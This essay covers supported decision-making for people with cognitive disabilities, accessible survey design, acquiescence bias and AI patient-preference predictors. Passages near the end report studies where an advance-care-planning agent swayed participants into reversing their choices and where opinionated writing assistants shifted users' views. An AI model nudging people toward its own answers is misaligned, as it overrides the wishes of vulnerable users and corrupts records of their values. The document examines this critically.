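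For longer interventions, a neutral rule is hard to write. A rule based only on danger would let the state stop a mountaineer from climbing. If the rule exempts her because she understands and weighs the risk, it contains a functional test, and the committee would say that the test discriminates in effect because people with disabilities fail it more often. States must then choose between restraining some people who know what they are doing, leaving some people to die who would later have wanted help, and using a test that the committee rejects. For a grave and irreversible harm, the test seems the least bad option, if someone has first made a serious attempt at support. That would not justify using it for minor decisions, such as whether Ben may buy a dog.

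### States that keep substitutes

Many governments have decided that Article 12 allows substituted decision-making or have entered reservations to protect it. In August 2026, Ireland told the UN committee that it would keep its reservation and continue to allow the practice where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026). The New Zealand Law Commission likewise concludes that human rights law allows decisions on another person's behalf in some situations.

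Loper and Petersen defend this kind of reading. They argue that the committee's general comments deserve careful consideration but do not bind states. They also think the committee's strictness may have discouraged reform. It has criticised Canada and Australia, leaders in supported decision-making, for not complying fully. A government that has done nothing may conclude that partial reform would bring criticism anyway. Hong Kong has had obligations under the convention since 2008, but its 2018 report to the committee did not disclose how many adults were under guardianship.

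This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since governments have other reasons to avoid an expensive and complicated reform. The committee has not softened its view. In its 2025 reviews, which the International Disability Alliance reprints, it told Canada to eliminate substituted decision-making and urged the European Union to press its member states to replace that practice.

The committee has a practical reason to distrust compromise. It found that many people in Finland were still under guardianship despite reforms, and that local guidelines could limit access to the country's support service. Kohn reports something similar from the United States, where full guardianships appear to be much more common than limited ones, even though they are almost never legally justified. Even someone with severe dementia can usually choose what to wear and whom to see. Judges tend to use an easy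 and familiar option when they have one, so a rule that allows substitute decision-makers only as a last resort may change little.

Abolishing guardianship before support exists would be risky too. Ben has Rosa and Tom, but a man who has lived in an institution for forty years may know nobody except the staff. Without a guardian or a supporter, he would have full legal capacity but no practical way to open a bank account. Loper and Petersen would let states build up support gradually, which is realistic but gives governments an excuse for delay. One way to limit that excuse would be to require every application for a substitute decision-maker to include evidence of the support already tried. A judge would then have to refuse the application if nobody had offered Ben a simpler contract, a visit to the shelter or a supporter he trusted.

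## Learning the values of people who find them hard to express

Rosa found out which dog Ben wanted by taking him to walk both of them. She would have learned much less from a form asking him to rate "I value the companionship of animals" from 0 to 3, and she might have decided that he had no clear wishes. A household AI that describes two possible weeks in long columns of text could make the same mistake, giving Ben a low β because of how it presented the choice rather than because of his wishes.

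### How a question can hide the answer

People with cognitive disabilities often have trouble with negative wording, complicated rating scales, and questions about time, frequency or abstract ideas, according to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*. Each gives the person an extra task. If the AI asks "How often would you rather not get up early for a dog?", Ben has to work out the negative, picture many mornings and estimate a frequency before he can say what he wants.

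Kooijmans, van Langen and colleagues (2024), in *Does adapting a self-report instrument to improve its cognitive accessibility*, tried out a standard Dutch questionnaire about everyday skills on adults with a mild intellectual disability or an IQ just above that range. One statement mentioned weighing pros and cons, and someone thought it was about cooking. Another was about how often people refrain from hurting others, and someone who never hurt anyone answered "never", which meant that they never refrained from it.

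Some people also don't respond at all when questions assume fluent reading. *Why ask them?* (Kooijmans, 2025) cites a study of loneliness among people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, in which 83 per cent responded to an accessible questionnaire and 25 per cent to a less accessible one. People who don't respond have no influence on the result, just like raters whom a program never asks.

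Carers who answer for someone are good at judging things they can see, such as whether the person can do a certain job, and they often remember better than the person how many times something happened. They are less reliable about what goes on in the person's mind. In another study that Kooijmans cites, carers and relatives reported mental health problems in 24 per cent of the people they assessed, while almost 68 per cent of the people themselves reported such problems. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the gap is too wide for a carer's answer to replace the person's own.

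### Agreeing with whatever the interviewer asks

Some people say yes to a question whatever it is about, which researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. Researchers can measure it by asking a question and its opposite. Suppose that in a care home of 100 people, 40 want a dog there and 60 don't. Thirty of them, 12 who want a dog and 18 who don't, say yes to everything. If a researcher asks "Do you want a dog here?", 58 people say yes. If she asks "Do you want to keep dogs out?", 72 say yes. That makes 130 yeses from 100 people, and the extra 30 come from the people who always agree.

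She can subtract 30 from each total, which leaves 28 people for the dog and 42 against, or 40 per cent in favour. That percentage is right only because the 30 people who always agree happen to want a dog in the same proportion as everyone else. The correction doesn't show what those 30 people want, so to count their values she has to find a better way of asking them.

How often people with intellectual disabilities simply agree depends on the question, and a biased answer becomes more likely the more mental effort the question takes. Researchers have still screened people for this tendency. *The World Health Organization Quality of Life instrument* describes a "Test of Acquiescence" that people with intellectual disabilities had to pass before joining a Brazilian study of quality of life, so those who failed could not rate their own lives in the study.

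A researcher in the north of England who talked with 29 people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities thinks the interviewer is often at fault when their answers seem contradictory. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* describes a man whose support staff chose his clothes every morning. When the interviewer asked if he was happy with that, he said he was quite happy, but when she asked if he would rather pick his own clothes, he said he would. He may have taken the first question to be about whether he was happy in general, though his answers look like agreement bias. Another man said twice that he didn't know what a character in a story should do. The interviewer then suggested one thing and its opposite, and he accepted both, perhaps because saying "I don't know" hadn't ended the conversation.

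People without disabilities also tend to agree regardless of what they are asked. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* argues that this tendency makes false beliefs look more common than they are in surveys of the general public. Interviewers use follow-up questions to check whether someone has understood, but Conrad, Davis and colleagues warn in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* that these questions can encourage people to agree.

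### What pictures, fewer options and a second session change

After the first round of interviews, Kooijmans and colleagues rewrote 30 of the questionnaire's items with help from people with mild intellectual disabilities. They shortened the sentences and added photographs, which seven out of eight people preferred to drawings or symbols. On the original scale, people had to give one number to cover whether they could do something, whether they needed help and how often they did it. In the new version, they first said whether they could do it and then how often they did.

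The same people answered the new version about three months later:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Times someone called a question difficult | 44 | 16 |
| Answers showing good understanding | 65% | 86% |
| Scores that matched the person's own description | 71% | 88% |
| Scores that were too high | 24% | 8% |

People's scores also moved closer to the ones their carers gave. Much of the overrating with the original version came from the scale, but a researcher using it might have concluded that people with intellectual disabilities overrate themselves.

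The study had fewer than 20 participants. Nobody answered the original version twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers who judged the answers had also done the interviews and knew which version each person had seen. The questionnaire was about skills, which an observer can partly check. It is reasonable to expect clearer questions to help with values too, but the study didn't test this.

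The interviews in England were about people's wishes and opinions. The interviewer usually split each one into two sessions a week apart and typed up the first before the second, so she could return to anything unclear. She used 36 picture cards. Some people barely looked at them, while one woman went through them, pointing to what she liked and didn't like.

People who hear a list of options often pick the last one, perhaps because they have forgotten the others. When the interviewer suspected this, she reversed the order and asked again. She also split lists into separate yes-or-no questions to avoid the problem. One woman agreed loudly that couples could hold hands, spend time together, cuddle and kiss, then stopped smiling and said no to sex. Her firm no suggests she meant her earlier answers.

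She generally discarded a bare yes or no if nothing else the person said or did supported it, but kept the rest of that person's interview. This seems much better than screening out raters. The man who accepted both suggestions about the story spoke clearly elsewhere in his interview, including about someone he loved and why he kept it secret.

Pictures can help people with dementia too. In a method called Talking Mats, the person places picture cards on a mat, under symbols for good, bad or in between, and can move them at any time. The mat keeps earlier answers in view, so there is less to remember. Joan Murphy and colleagues (2010) used the method to ask 31 people with dementia about their well-being, and found it worked better than ordinary or structured conversation. Murphy helped to develop the method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

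### AI that rewrites a text or finishes a sentence

A chatbot can turn the animal shelter's twelve-page contract into short sentences within seconds. Developers also train models specifically to simplify text. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers used pairs of rewrites, one better suited to the target reading level than the other, to train a model that simplifies Russian. They compared versions of the model mainly by the difficulty scores another program gave the rewrites, though people also judged whether the texts were simple, natural and faithful to the original. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) describes pairs built from the outputs of four language models.

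A low difficulty score doesn't show that Ben would understand the contract. Short sentences can also leave out something he needs to know, such as that the shelter keeps the fee if he returns the dog. A better test is to ask readers to explain the text in their own words. Kooijmans and colleagues did this with their questionnaire's instructions, and people recalled only about two of the ten main points. The rewritten instructions were easier by every readability measure, but people recalled fewer than four.

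Communication aids help people who can't speak or who find it tiring. A man might select the pictures for "dog" and "tired", and a language model could turn them into "I'm too tired to walk the dog." But he may have meant that the dog looks tired. The model's sentence is fluent, so a listener can't tell that the model supplied most of it. Stephanie Valencia and colleagues (2023) let 12 people who use such aids try several AI features. They saw that the features could save them effort, but they wanted the results to sound like them and to stay under their control.

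In *Transforming Perceptions* (2025), Hadar Souval, Haber and colleagues propose, but don't test, a "cognitive copilot" that would help people with cognitive disabilities plan, communicate and get around. They also describe focus groups in which 56 disabled people tried a chatbot that often portrayed disabled people as passive, sad and lonely. If a chatbot like that drafted Ben's messages, Carla might think he wanted a dog because he was lonely, when he just likes dogs.

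A household AI that learns from such messages should therefore store both what the person selected and the finished sentence. Otherwise it will partly learn the values of the model that wrote the sentence.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Some people can't express a choice when a decision has to be made. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision when doctors need one. Relatives often have to guess what the patient would want, and in studies using hypothetical medical situations they guess wrong about a third of the time.

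In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics are associated with which answers. If a patient were unconscious after an accident, doctors could enter her details and get the probability that she would want a certain treatment. They might use this estimate to start a discussion with her family, or as a default that the family could reject.

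Critics objected that this would treat Ana as a typical member of her group. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to train a language model on her own emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about her values. They compare the model to a "digital psychological twin" and are still working on a prototype.

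In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that such a model doesn't help, whether or not the person wrote down their wishes. If Ana once wrote in an email that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family can read it in context and doesn't need a model. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but it will be based on what other people tend to want. This is a strong objection, but it overlooks cases where a thousand messages each contain a faint clue and no relative has time to read them all. Even then, the family should be able to see which messages the prediction relied on.

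### How accurate the predictions are

Researchers test a predictor on people who can still say what they want. They ask each person what they would want in an imaginary situation, keep the answer from the predictor, and compare that answer with the prediction and with a relative's guess.

The first predictor built with machine learning used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, according to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* reports that the predictor did at least as well as relatives at predicting whether people over 50 would want treatment after a cardiac arrest. Earp and colleagues put its average accuracy at up to 70.6 per cent. Relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025).

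Those figures are close, and neither means much unless we know how often people agree anyway. If 65 out of 100 people want resuscitation, someone who always guesses yes will be right 65 per cent of the time without knowing anything about them.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a predictor is right for 78 per cent of a group of 80 people and 38 per cent of a group of 20. Its overall accuracy is 70 per cent, but a coin toss would be more accurate for the smaller group. This could easily happen, because preferences about the end of life differ between groups. In the United States, for example, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust.

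Supporters of personalised models cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes about 85 per cent as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The model therefore got less than 85 per cent of the answers right.

### What nobody can test

A predictor's success with people who can answer doesn't show that it works for people who can't. An unconscious patient can't confirm the prediction. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody will know whether the prediction was right. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, and may answer differently than they would have before.

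A researcher at the University of Washington plans to check a model's predictions by asking patients who survive, and are able to answer, whether it was right. According to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, he eventually aims for an accuracy of about two-thirds, which is roughly what relatives already achieve. Survivors' answers may also mislead, since people who recover well are more likely to be glad of the treatment than those who died would have been.

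Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their minds about end-of-life care, in ways that were hard to predict. A model trained on Margo's old letters would probably predict what she wanted when she wrote them, but its accuracy wouldn't settle whether doctors should follow those wishes now.

Someone who has had a profound cognitive disability since birth has written no emails and couldn't have answered the survey, so a predictor would have to rely on data from people with very different lives.

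### An AI agent that changed people's answers

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built an agent called ACPAgent for advance care planning, in which people say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Fifteen adults in Singapore told it which daily activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five situations, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. After each choice, the agent gave a recommendation with reasons, and the person said whether they agreed. Their responses went into the instructions for the next round.

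Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7 per cent, but in nine of those cases they had chosen the opposite before they saw the recommendation. The agent matched people's first choices only 56 times, or 75 per cent. Giving everyone the most common answer to each situation would have matched 53 of those choices, although nobody could have known the most common answers beforehand.

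The agent contradicted people 19 times, and in nearly half of those cases they came to agree with it. Sim and colleagues suggest that its detailed reasons helped people reflect. That may be true, since someone might not have thought about the strain on their family until the agent mentioned it. But the figures would be the same if people had simply given in to a confident explanation. One participant noticed the opposite problem, saying that the agent "just followed what I want".

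These participants were mostly well educated and could make the decision themselves. A person used to carers deciding for them might give in more often.

An AI can also change people's views without recommending anything. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. A communication aid that completes someone's sentences could have a similar effect every day. If another AI then learned the person's values from those sentences, the values would match the aid's suggestions, and the aid would seem to have predicted them accurately even if it had influenced them.

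### Which methods AI developers have used in training

| Method | How far it has got | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible questions | Researchers use them in interviews and assessments | None in the studies above |
| Models that simplify text | Developers have built and tested them | Pairs of better and worse rewrites |
| Predictor based on a survey | Researchers have tested it on people who can answer | Survey data from 1,811 people |
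| ACPAgent | Fifteen people have tried it | None from its users, whose answers go into the instructions for an existing model |
| Personalised language-model predictor | Proposal, with an unfinished prototype | The person's own writing and records |

The pairs used for simplification show which text is better, but not how anyone wants to live. Using accessible questions to collect the choices that train a chatbot's reward model is still a proposal. The standard formula would work, because it handles a choice between two photographs as well as a choice between two paragraphs. Collecting the choices this way would cost more, since each rater might need two sessions and a patient interviewer.

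### Keeping the tool's preferences out of the answer

Sim and colleagues had people choose before they saw the recommendation, which is the main reason we can tell how often the recommendation changed their minds. A household AI should also ask for a person's choice before recommending anything, then record their answers from before and after. If Ben changes his mind after an explanation, Rosa can ask him what changed it.

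Some participants wanted a human to approve whatever the agent decided. That would catch obvious mistakes, but the human can also influence the answer. Kooijmans recalls that members of a youth council at a Dutch care provider were surprised by how well the provider had scored in a satisfaction survey, and suspected that the carers who helped with the forms had swayed the answers. The helper should be someone with nothing to gain from the result.

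The best safeguard for predictors is to use them while people can still object. One proposal is for the model to draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves. Funer and Hempeler argue that a deliberate statement should outrank even an accurate prediction, because making it is an act of self-determination and not just evidence of what someone would want. They would put more effort into helping people make such statements. That seems right, and a draft the person has corrected would be their own decision rather than the model's guess. But people who agree easily might approve a bad draft, so the model should offer at least two different drafts and not say which one it predicted.

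Ben's household could use a similar check. As well as shuffling the order of the two weeks, the AI would sometimes show Ben photographs of a muddy walk and sometimes of a sunny one. If he picks the dog every time, the choice is very probably his own. If his answer depends on the photographs, the AI should record that it doesn't yet know what he wants, and Rosa can take him for another walk.
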